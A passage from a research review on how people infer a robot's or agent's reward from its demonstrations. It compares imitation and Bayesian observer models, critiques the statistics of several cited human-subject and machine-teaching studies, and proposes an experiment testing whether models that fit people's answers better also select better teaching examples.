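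In the inference model, each choice by the player makes it seem more likely that the chosen machine dispenses the player's favorite food, and less likely that the rejected one does. People then apply their own tastes to what they have learned. The researchers used this approximation because the full Bayesian calculation was intractable. The imitation model only learns which machines the player tends to choose. Pure imitation would fail completely with the player who had the opposite tastes, so the researchers added a parameter w that can turn the learned values V upside down:

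V_own = (1 − w) V + w (1 − V)

The inference model performed best with both players and for almost every participant. It also outperformed an imitation model that learns from the rejected machine as well as the chosen one, and a model that learns how the player ranks the machines but nothing about the foods.

The journal's reviewers found it unclear why the two main models made different predictions about the middle-ranked machine, according to the published review of Collette and colleagues. The difference comes from the formula. If the learned values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, setting w to 1 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which leaves the middle machine's value unchanged. But someone who likes two of the foods almost equally and hates the third should choose the middle machine nearly as often as the best one. The inference model can fit this person because, as Collette and colleagues explain, its free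 parameters, which are meant to describe how beliefs change, can also capture how much each participant likes each food.

Some of the inference model's advantage may therefore come from describing people's tastes better rather than their learning. The researchers could have separated the two by measuring how much each participant liked each food and giving both models that information.

The choices are some evidence against simple inversion. After watching the player with opposite tastes, people chose their best machine about as often as after watching the similar player, but they chose the worst one more often and the middle one less often. If they had inverted what they saw, with some errors, they should have chosen the best machine less often, the worst one more often, and the middle one just as often.

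Ibs and colleagues compared the two strategies in a task much closer to learning from a robot. In the experiment described earlier, people guided a robot through the original layout and a rearranged one. The reward-based model was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a single reward function rather than a probability for each possible one. The imitation model was Lage and colleagues' Gaussian random field, with a softmax that converted its output into probabilities.

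The reward-based model gave the participants' routes a higher likelihood in both layouts. In the rearranged layouts, the imitation model explained 19 of the 224 routes better, and 16 of those 19 came from trials with more than seven features. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that people imitate when the reward is hard to infer. But the researchers don't report how many of the 224 routes came from those trials, so we can't tell how much more common imitation was in them.

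We also can't tell whether anyone imitated. A person who has inferred the reward will sometimes make moves that happen to fit the imitation model better. If this happened on one route in ten, we would expect about 22 such routes even if no one imitated. We could estimate how often it happens by simulating routes from the reward-based model.

The number of routes is puzzling too. Seventeen people with 32 trials each should have produced 544 routes in the rearranged layouts. The paper doesn't explain why it reports only 224, which is exactly what seven people would produce.

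The imitation model may also have been a weak baseline. It made a larger share of bad moves in the original layout than in the rearranged one, although imitation should work best where the demonstrations took place. This may be because the model compares only cells and their neighbors, so it can't represent an imitator who joins a demonstrated route and follows it.

The softmax could also make the imitation model overconfident, which would sharply lower its likelihood whenever a participant made a move to which it gave a low probability. The paper doesn't mention a lapse rate or a fitted scale that could correct this. Finally, participants were trying to find the lowest-cost route and mostly did well, so a model that plans well had an advantage regardless of how people arrived at their routes.

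The likelihoods therefore favor inference in both studies, but only over these versions of imitation. Lage and colleagues found much more imitation in a similar task, in an experiment that the next section describes.

### A few types or a continuous range

If people do infer rewards, it is still unclear how many rewards they consider. They might sort others into a few types, such as selfish and generous, or they might have graded beliefs about how much each feature matters to someone. Stanley and colleagues cite Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), among others, as evidence for graded beliefs, but argue that earlier work hadn't compared enough alternatives to settle the question.

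The test used the 83 people's predictions of how four computer-controlled players would divide points. For this test, the Utility Bayesian Model used 441 combinations of two weights, one for the player's own points and one for the other person's. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of all the predictions, so lower scores are better. The last column converts each score into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to a person's prediction.

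| Model | What it assumes about the observer | Score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian | Updates beliefs about 441 combinations of weights | 5,811 | 65% |
| No Learning | Has beliefs about the weights but never updates them | 10,684 | 45% |
| No Memory | Uses only the choice seen immediately before | 12,058 | 40% |
| Stochastic | Guesses | 13,272 | 37% |
| Good versus Evil | Sorts players by whether they value others' points positively or negatively | 14,640 | 33% |
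| Canonical Social Value Orientation | Considers altruistic, selfish and competitive types | 16,905 | 28% |
| Perfect Oracle | Knows the four true types and how common each one is | 17,381 | 27% |

The score for guessing looks wrong. With 160 predictions per person, there were 13,280 in total, and a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 would score 9,205. The reported score is almost exactly one point per prediction. We would expect this if the model drew a new random probability between 0 and 1 each time, which would also explain why the researchers averaged it over 1,000 runs.

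If 9,205 is the right baseline, the Utility Bayesian Model is the only model in the table that does better than guessing. The No Learning model should have been able to reach 9,205 by setting both weights to zero, so there may also be a problem with how it was fitted or scored.

The three models with types probably score so far below guessing because their predictions are overconfident. The Perfect Oracle includes only four possible players, so after a few choices it assigns nearly all the probability to one of them. Its score then drops sharply whenever a participant's prediction differs from the model's. Its prior was also fixed, while the Utility Bayesian Model was fitted to each participant. With a free lapse rate, any of these models could have scored at least as well as guessing. Their scores alone therefore don't rule out that people think in types.

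Stanley and colleagues got much better evidence from a larger search. They laid a 5-by-5 grid over the two weights and tried every set of three or four points as the types that people might have in mind, for a total of 14,950 models. They also tried a random sample of sets with five or six types. This time they fitted the prior for each model. The best model scored slightly above 8,500. After they refitted it to each participant, it scored about 8,470, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53 percent.

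The Utility Bayesian Model was still 2,659 points ahead. Its extra flexibility can't explain the lead, because the AIC would subtract only 415 points if the model has five parameters per person (a mean and a spread for each weight, plus the temperature). Its finer grid doesn't explain the lead either, because a version with the same 5-by-5 grid gave similar results.

The comparison lacks a good imitation model. The programmed players faced the same eight payoff patterns repeatedly, so a participant could remember what a player had done in each pattern and predict the same choice next time, without thinking about weights. The No Memory model can't do this because it keeps only the previous choice. Stanley and colleagues point out that their result doesn't single out Bayesian inference, since other mechanisms can also combine memory with new evidence.

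### When the agent may not know its options

All the models so far assume that the observer and the agent see the same options. Rane and colleagues dropped this assumption in the experiment about walkers who may not notice that they can pass through certain buildings. The 100 participants watched four walkers, each on three maps. Across the four walkers, participants' judgments of the preferred goal correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and at 0.757 with the model that infers only the reward.

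A correlation across four points is very imprecise, and the difference between the models came mainly from one walker. This walker preferred the pink goal but overlooked the passages, so it reached the pink goal on only one of the three maps. The reward-only model gave a high probability that the walker preferred yellow, while 70 percent of participants correctly said pink. For each of the other walkers, at least 98 percent of participants were right.

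The experiment shows that most people can make this inference, but it also prompted them to. The instructions explained that some walkers overlook the passages, and participants had to say each time whether the walker had noticed them. Without these hints, more people might have given the reward-only model's answer. Even with them, 30 percent gave that answer for the difficult walker. Each participant saw only one difficult walker, which isn't enough to tell whether these people ignored what the walker knew or were just careless.

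### Held-out scores and recovery checks

These studies differ a lot in how well they guard against overfitting and mimicry.

| Study | Measure | Held-out data | Recovery check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Correlation with average ratings | Yes, through bootstrap cross-validation | None reported for these two experiments |
| Collette and colleagues | BIC and Bayesian model selection | No, only a penalty for parameters | Yes, for the models |
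| Rane and colleagues | Correlation across four walkers | No | None reported |
| Ibs and colleagues | Likelihood of the routes | No, but no fitting to participants reported | None reported |
| Stanley and colleagues, first experiment | Likelihood of the predictions | No | For parameters, but not for these rival models |

No study in the table used both held-out data and model recovery. The lack of held-out data matters least for Ibs and colleagues, because their models apparently learned only from the demonstrations and then predicted what people did. It matters more for Collette and colleagues, where the fitted parameters may reflect people's tastes. Their confusion matrices show that the two main models can be told apart when one of them is true, but they can't show what happens when people imitate but have tastes the imitation model can't represent.

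Despite these weaknesses, the results have two things in common. People use more than the latest action they saw, and models with very few hypotheses describe their inferences poorly, whether the hypotheses are fixed goals, a handful of types, or agents who know all their options.

But the studies mostly varied what the observer considers possible. The reward-based models that update beliefs with Bayes' rule all use some version of the soft observer's likelihood. We can therefore learn little from the agreement about whether people rule rewards out completely.

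### From grids and games to robot motion

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit rival observer models to people's judgments about a robot's reward. Two robot studies come close. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot demonstrations to correct a reward it had learned badly. The robot asked for them without any context, after acting on its current reward, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. People who only saw the robot act had to infer what it had learned incorrectly, which is an observer's problem. However, the study measured how good the robot's reward was afterwards, not what people had believed about it.

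*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) studied how often people compensated for a robot's disturbances when these were more or less probable, and fit two models to each participant. One was a statistical regression, and the other came from prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities. The two models produced very similar curves, but the paper prefers the prospect theory model because its parameters have a psychological meaning. The study is about risk, and neither model infers what the robot is trying to achieve.

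For now, we have to extrapolate cautiously from grids and games. A player in the money game has two options, which a person can easily compare. A robot arm can move in countless ways, so people are probably much less able to judge whether a movement was the best one available. A model of an exact observer could therefore describe people well in the game but badly when they watch the arm.

People also have to perceive the features. Tile colors and numbers of points are easy to see, but the distance between two moving cars or a change in acceleration is not. The Euclidean distance is meant to capture errors in perception, which the money game can't test because its options have no physical shape.

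The amount of evidence also differs. Collette and colleagues showed each person 100 choices by each player, while a robot trying to teach someone may show only a few examples. A model that is wrong about the first five choices can still fit well over all hundred, but not if there are only five examples.

Seeing a demonstrator's movements may also make people imitate more. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* told participants what a demonstrator had chosen but didn't show them the movements. The paper leaves open whether its results would hold if people could see the movements, and suggests that they might then learn as much from another person's actions as from their own experience.

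The broad findings are more likely to carry over to a new domain than the numbers. People who notice that an alien ignored a gap in a wall will probably also notice that a car didn't take a gap in traffic. But sensitivity changed by a factor of four between two tasks in the same mazes, so neither value is likely to be right for a driving simulator. Even the ranking of models can reverse between domains, as explained in the previous section.

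### Models that these studies never compared

None of these studies fitted the exact, threshold and soft observers to the same answers, or compared the reward, Euclidean and strategy distances by how well they fit those answers. Huang and colleagues compared the three distances for a simulated car, but by how well the examples chosen with each one taught people.

The comparisons also lack a model of an observer who expects to be taught. Ho and colleagues fitted their models of doing and showing to demonstrators' routes, separately for each reward function and each set of instructions. People who were asked to show the reward did things that make no sense if the only aim is to reach the goal, such as looping at the border between two safe colors. This supports the showing model as an account of demonstrators, but an observer may not recognize a loop as a message. In the study by Ibs and colleagues,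 algorithms selected the demonstrations to be informative. If participants guessed this, they may have learned more from the demonstrations than either model allows.

Published comparisons have tested imitation against only two reward-based models, one that selects a single best reward and one that approximates the inference about slot machines. Ibs and colleagues plan to test Bayesian versions, which can represent uncertainty about the reward. This uncertainty spreads probability over several moves, so the likelihood falls less when a person does something unexpected, and the results could be quite different.

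Imitation also hasn't been compared with a model in which people are unsure what the robot is able to do. In the mud example, an imitator who sees one 3-step detour would predict a 10-step detour, and so would someone who believes that the robot's wheels can't enter mud. Unless the experimenter asks what people think the robot can do, a comparison between imitation and the usual reward-based observers would count both people as imitators.

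## Whether the model that fits best also selects the best examples

The researchers in the previous section fitted models to people's answers but did not use the best-fitting model to teach anyone. Teaching experiments measure how much people learn from the examples each model selects, without testing how well each model predicts people's answers.

### Driving examples from six observer models

Huang and colleagues used the exact observer and five approximate ones to select examples of their simulated car's driving. The approximate observers combine a threshold or soft observer with the reward, Euclidean or strategy distance. The highway had three lanes and one other car, which affected the simulated car's options in three situations. When the simulated car had to merge, it could do so in front of the other car or behind it. When it was behind the other car, it could stay there or change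 lanes to pass. When it was being tailgated, it could speed up or change lanes.

Each participant saw one model's examples and then answered six questions, one for each of these strategies. The score for a question was the person's confidence, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. After exclusions, 161 people remained, about 27 per model.

People who saw the Euclidean threshold observer's examples learned the most, and scored significantly higher than people who saw the exact observer's single example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. The choice of distance had only a marginal effect (p = 0.07), with the Euclidean distance doing best and the reward distance worst. There was no detectable difference between threshold and soft observers. The paper gives 163 error degrees of freedom for this analysis, which is more than 161 people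 allow. Perhaps the analysis counted the people in the strategy condition twice, once as threshold observers and once as soft ones.

The researchers chose to compare the Euclidean threshold observer with the exact one because it had the highest average score, and then ran the test on those same scores. The highest of five averages is usually high partly by chance, so its lead is probably larger than the true difference. Multiplying the p value of 0.025 by five, to allow for five possible winners, gives 0.125. This correction is somewhat too strict, but the evidence is clearly weaker than the original p value suggests. Testing the winner and the exact observer again on new participants would have avoided the problem.

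The experiment also produced the data needed to test which model best predicts people's answers. The researchers know which examples each participant saw, the four trajectories in each question and which one the participant chose. They could fit all six models to everyone's choices, including those of people who saw another model's examples, and check whether the Euclidean threshold observer also has the highest likelihood.

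In a follow-up study, 28 people saw eight random examples. People learned more from the Euclidean threshold observer's examples than from the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and they seem to have learned less from the exact observer's example. The simulations had suggested that selected examples would have a much larger advantage, because random examples taught very little to any simulated learner except the exact observer. Real people either learned more from the random examples than the models predict or less from the selected ones. The comparison with random examples is weaker than the one between the six models, because the random group took part later and people could not be randomly assigned to it.

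### Showing every strategy

The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03), but the strategies the examples covered mattered a lot. People did well on a question if they had seen the car use the same strategy. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each question. If people had seen the car merge behind twice and never in front, the count was 2 for the question about merging behind and −2 for the one about merging in front. The count correlated with people's scores at 0.83. The reported p value corresponds to about 42 data points, which would be six questions in each of seven conditions. These points are not independent, since the same people answered all six questions in a condition. The researchers also measured the pattern in the same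 data in which they had noticed it, so the correlation may be lower in a new experiment.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model based only on inverse reinforcement learning doesn't fully capture how people generalize. People might copy what they have seen, consider features the model lacks, or decide which strategy the car will use before imagining a trajectory. But an observer who follows Bayes' rule exactly can also predict worse after seeing only one strategy. Suppose the mud penalty in the earlier example is really 4, and the person considers 0, 2, 4 and 8 equally likely. If avoiding a patch takes a 5-step detour, the robot would drive through it, and before seeing any examples the person gives this a probability of 0.75. After seeing the robot take a 3-step detour, an exact observer rules out 0 and 2. The probability of the right answer then falls to 0.50, even though the probability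 of the true penalty has doubled from 0.25 to 0.50.

A robot that selects examples by the probability of the true weights, as in this experiment, would count that detour as a success. The poor results after one-sided examples may therefore come from the selection criterion rather than the observer model. If people must predict the robot's behavior, the robot should select the examples that most improve their predictions across the situations they are likely to face.

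Huang and colleagues instead added a bonus for covering new strategies. The bonus takes effect only once further examples no longer noticeably raise the probability of the true weights, and the observer model also selects these extra examples. They tested this on two new groups, with 53 people after exclusions. One group saw the Euclidean threshold observer's examples with the added coverage, and the other saw eight random environments, one for each strategy, including two strategies for situations where the other car doesn't matter.

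The group with the observer model and coverage did significantly better than the earlier random group (p = 0.049), while the group with only coverage did not (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the observer model is useful, but acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple tests. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the two new groups, which would be more informative because both saw every strategy and only one saw examples that an observer model had selected. It reports a marginal overall effect of coverage (F(1, 107) = 1.82, p = 0.07), but this F value corresponds to a p value of about 0.18, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

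### Matching the examples to imitation or reward inference

Lage and colleagues began with simulations of three tasks: a 9-by-9 grid, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment. In each task, they selected one set of examples for learners who infer rewards and one for learners who imitate, then gave both sets to both kinds of simulated learner. When the model of the learner was exactly right, as it was in these simulations, learners generally reconstructed the robot's behavior best from the examples selected for them. One exception was Pac-Man, where the reward-inferring learner did about as well with the examples meant for imitators.

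The researchers then tested 147 people on the grid and the HIV task. In the HIV task, participants saw bar graphs of six blood markers and predicted which of two drugs, if any, the agent would give. The table compares people's share of correct answers with the two models' predictions for the same questions.

| Task and examples | If people imitate | If people infer rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|
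| HIV, selected for imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV, selected for reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid, selected for imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid, selected for reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

When the researchers asked participants in the HIV task how they had decided, 78 percent described some form of imitation and only one person described reward inference. People also gave about one more correct answer out of nine with the examples selected for imitation (p < 0.001). In this task, the model that best matched people's explanations also selected the better examples, but the researchers did not compare how likely each model made people's answers.

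The advantage of 0.12 was only about a third of what the imitation model predicted, and part of it may not be due to imitation. The examples chosen for imitators showed separate patients' states, while those chosen for reward inference showed short sequences of treatment, and people may have found separate states easier to look up. Each method also had only one set of examples per task, so one set may have been unusually good or bad.

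In the grid, the two sets of examples taught people equally well, even though both models predicted a large difference. The predicted differences could have canceled out because people used different methods. If 25 percent of participants inferred rewards, 29 percent imitated, and the rest guessed among the five actions, the average score would be 0.37 with either set.

But people's explanations don't fit this account well. The 20 participants who described reward inference scored 0.66 on average and did about equally well with both sets, although the reward-based model predicted 0.22 with the examples for imitators and 1.00 with the other set. A sample of 20 could miss a sizable difference, but these participants still seem to have learned more from the examples for imitators than the model did. People's use of other features made them less accurate than a perfectly matched model, but Lage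 and colleagues suggest it may also have helped them with examples that didn't match.

When people use different methods, the most common one isn't necessarily the best basis for selecting examples. Examples selected for reward inference have a higher average predicted score on the grid than examples selected for imitation when more than 46 percent of people infer rewards and nobody guesses. If 48 percent infer rewards and 52 percent imitate, a model comparison would correctly find that imitation is more common, but the robot should use the examples selected for reward inference, because they give an average score of 0.54 instead of 0.51.

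### Predicting which questions are hard

A model can also predict well which questions people will find difficult without helping the robot select better examples. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues used their difficulty measure to sort the test questions into three groups. People correctly answered 86 percent of the easy questions, 71 percent of the middle ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. The researchers had assumed that people would know after the examples whether each feature was good or bad, rather than fitting the beliefs behind the measure to anyone's answers.

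The same experiment compared examples selected with a model of people's beliefs to examples selected by considering single deviations from the robot's route. The results for 212 people showed no overall difference (p = 0.49). With the belief model's examples, people answered more hard questions correctly (44 percent against 37) but fewer easy ones (83 percent against 90). An observer who rules rewards out exactly would be equally uncertain about the weights after seeing any of the sets, so that observer's uncertainty cannot explain the differences on hard and easy questions.

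The lower score on easy questions came entirely from the version of the method that did not introduce the features gradually. Half the participants saw examples that did. In that half, the belief model's examples led to 91 percent correct answers on easy questions, about the same as the two sets selected without the belief model. In the other half, the belief model's examples led to only 75 percent.

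This weaker version also used the belief model differently. In two of the three tasks, it would have needed fewer examples than the other versions, so the researchers kept the numbers equal by selecting examples with 70 percent of the greatest predicted gain instead of the most informative ones. The result therefore provides less evidence about the examples the method would normally select.

People also rated the belief model's examples as requiring more mental effort, which makes sense because the method selects behavior a person would not have expected. None of the observer models in the earlier sections accounts for mental effort. If surprising examples are tiring or confusing, these models may overestimate how much people learn from them.

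### Adding tests and feedback

Lee and colleagues (2024) updated the belief model during teaching and used it to select extra examples and questions. The model keeps many candidate sets of weights and gives lower probability to candidates that are further from being consistent with an example. It resembles a soft observer, except that it measures distance between weights rather than between trajectories.

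The study had 204 participants, 68 in each of three groups. One group only saw examples. Another also answered test questions and received feedback on them. The third received all of this plus extra examples and questions about whatever they had got wrong. Regret, the reward a person's predicted route loses compared with the best route, was 0.42 for examples alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the extra instruction. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant (p = 0.027), and it came mostly from the harder of the two tasks.

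This is good evidence for the whole teaching method, but it doesn't show whether the observer model contributed. People who answer questions and see their mistakes would probably learn more even if the robot had no model of their beliefs. To test the model's contribution, the researchers could give everyone tests, feedback and extra examples, using the model to select the extra examples for half the participants and selecting them at random for the rest.

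The answers that people gave during teaching would also be useful for fitting. Each answer follows a known series of examples and feedback, so researchers could compare the belief model's predictions with those of competing models. Lee and colleagues have published their data, so this would not require a new experiment.

### Whether recent teaching papers fit their models

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, reused a fixed series of examples from the 2024 study with 39 new participants. Some had to explain their answers to the practice questions. Others had to correct a wrong route, usually one that many people had given in the earlier study. Neither addition had a significant effect on the final tests.

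Narayan argues that the explanations support modeling people as inferring rewards. Two coders sorted 363 explanations from 25 people. Fifteen people mostly wrote about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them, while only two mostly referred to earlier examples. This suggests that pure imitation was rare in these tasks, but it doesn't distinguish between exact, threshold and soft observers, who would all write about costs. The examples were also designed for people who infer rewards, and having to explain every answer may have made people think more about trade-offs.

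In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein favor actions that are likely under the robot's true reward but unlikely under the rewards the user might currently believe in. They simulate those beliefs with Bayes' rule instead of estimating them from people's answers. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, select both environments and feedback, but they teach algorithms whose learning rules they know.

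None of these three papers fits an observer model to people's answers, so we cannot tell from them whether a better-fitting model would have selected better examples. Three papers are too few to say how common this is.

### Why a model that fits better can select worse examples

Suppose a robot can show people one of four sets of examples, and each set's true success rate is the share of test questions that people answer correctly after seeing it.

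| Example set | True success | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Model A fits better than model B by both mean squared error (0.004 against 0.040) and expected log-likelihood (−67.1 against −75.1 for 100 answers spread evenly over the four sets). But a robot that uses model A would show the third set, and people would answer 60 percent of the questions correctly. With model B it would show the fourth set, and they would answer 70 percent correctly.

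Model B underestimates every set by 0.20, which doesn't affect which set it chooses because only the order of the predictions matters. Model A makes almost no errors, but its one large error makes it rank the wrong set first.

A better response model can therefore improve the fit without changing which examples the robot selects. For example, a higher lapse rate greatly improved the exact observer's score in the earlier mud experiment, but it moves every predicted success rate towards chance by the same proportion, so the ranking of the example sets doesn't change. The actual success rates the model predicts do matter when the robot has to decide whether people have learned enough for it to stop.

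A constructed case shows how much it matters that selection favors examples the model overestimates. Suppose there are 1,000 sets with an average true success of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model's errors are independent of the true values and have the same standard deviation. We can estimate a set's true success from its prediction:

Expected true success = m + (s² / (s² + e²)) × (prediction − m)

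Here m is the average success, and true success and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviations s and e. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 0.83, but the set with that prediction will have an expected true success of only about 0.71. The best available set would reach about 0.76.

If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, the selected set would reach about 0.75. A more accurate model therefore selects better examples on average, as long as its errors are unrelated to what makes an example look informative. This is a good reason to expect models that fit better to also teach better at least some of the time.

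The errors of observer models probably don't meet that condition. The exact observer's single driving example was informative only because of differences between trajectories that a person might not see. The search for the most informative example selected the kind of environment where the assumption of exact inference is least realistic.

The data used for fitting may not reveal such errors. Suppose the robot drives through a patch of mud that it could have avoided with a 5-step detour. An exact observer and a threshold observer with a tolerance of 1 point both rule out a penalty of 8 and keep 0, 2 and 4, so answers collected after this example cannot show which model describes people better, however many there are. If the robot then takes a 3-step detour to avoid mud, the exact observer is certain that the penalty is 4, while the threshold observer still considers 2 possible. A robot that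 assumes an exact observer would stop after these two examples, leaving a person with that tolerance undecided between 2 and 4.

### A direct test in two stages

To find out whether fit predicts teaching, researchers have to measure both for the same models, using different participants for each:

1. Show people varied examples in several domains, such as driving, delivery and household tasks. Include random examples, one-sided examples, and some that early versions of the candidate models selected.
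2. Fit every candidate to people's answers with the same kind of response model, and score it on environments that were not used for fitting.
3. Freeze the fitted parameters, the selection algorithm, the number of examples and the final test questions.
4. Use each frozen model to select several sets of examples from a pool of new environments. Add random sets, and random sets that cover every strategy.
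5. Assign new participants to the sets at random, with all groups running at the same time, and compare their answers to the same test questions.

No candidate model should select the test questions, because they could then favor the examples that model selected. The test should include both easy and hard questions, since the 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues found opposite effects on the two.

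The experiment gives two numbers for each model m in each domain d. One is the held-out score S, measured as log-likelihood per answer. The other is the teaching gain G, the share of correct answers after the model's examples minus the share after random ones. The researcher can then estimate

G_md = a_d + b S_md + error

where a_d allows the average gain to differ between domains. If b is positive, models that fit better also tend to teach better within a domain.

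Comparing more models makes it less likely that the rankings by fit and by teaching will agree by chance. If fit and teaching were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly in one domain out of six with three models, but in only one out of 120 with five. Researchers can also count the domains in which the best-fitting model teaches best. If five models were equally likely to teach best, the best-fitting one would do so in at least five of eight domains only about 1 percent of the time.

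All the candidates should be models someone might seriously use for teaching. Including a random-guessing model could produce a strong relationship between fit and teaching, but that relationship wouldn't help a robot designer choose between two models that both fit reasonably well.

Researchers should also compare each model's predicted success on its own examples with people's actual success. For the constructed model A, the prediction was 0.72 and the actual share 0.60, so selection had favored examples whose success the model overestimated. Refitting the model with the selected examples and people's answers added to the data might correct this error. The researcher could then select new examples and test them on another group. If the gap closes after a few rounds, the original data probably lacked the right examples, but if it remains, the model probably lacks something about how people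 learn.

### How many people and how many examples

Most of these studies had too few people to detect moderate differences in teaching. Suppose one method leads to 60 percent correct answers and another to 70 percent, and each person answers six questions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about 60 people if a person's answers are independent. If a person's answers have a correlation of 0.2, which is plausible because some people learn better than others, each group needs about 120. With the same correlation, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would require nearly 500 people per group.

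Under the same assumptions, a study with 27 people per group, like the first driving study, could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. Narayan estimates from earlier studies that a larger experiment would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. With 40, it could reliably detect differences of about 17 points or more. A non-significant result from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that two models teach equally well.

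With five models, a random baseline, eight domains and 120 people per group, the full test would need 5,760 people if each took part in only one domain, or 1,920 if each learned about robots in three. The regression combines all the groups, so each group could probably be smaller.

More people per group would not help if each model selects only one set of examples. Suppose the success rates of sets selected by the same model have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A comparison of one set from each of two models would then typically be off by about 7 points, however many people took part. With ten sets from each model, the typical error falls to about 2 points. It is better to divide the participants among many sets and include the variation between sets when calculating the uncertainty.

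Comparing which examples the models select also requires showing each group the same number of examples. In the driving study, the exact observer's group saw one example while the random group saw eight. The near-zero correlation between number and score doesn't rule out an effect of number, because it comes from a handful of conditions that also differed in the kind of examples they included.

But making the number of examples equal can change the methods being compared, as it did in the 2022 experiment. Once Lage and colleagues' algorithm for reward inference has shown everything an exact observer needs, it fills any remaining places with random examples, which could be the cause of a poor result. Researchers could instead run two comparisons. In the first, every model selects the same number of examples, with a rule set in advance for filling the remaining places. In the second, each model's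 own stopping rule determines the number of examples, and the researchers report both how much people learned and how long they took.

The ranking of the models may also depend on how many examples people see. When Larian and colleagues gave simulated learners five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons between two trajectories did, but with unlimited feedback the comparisons narrowed it down more. Researchers could test for a similar reversal in people by showing different groups one, two, four or eight examples selected by each model.
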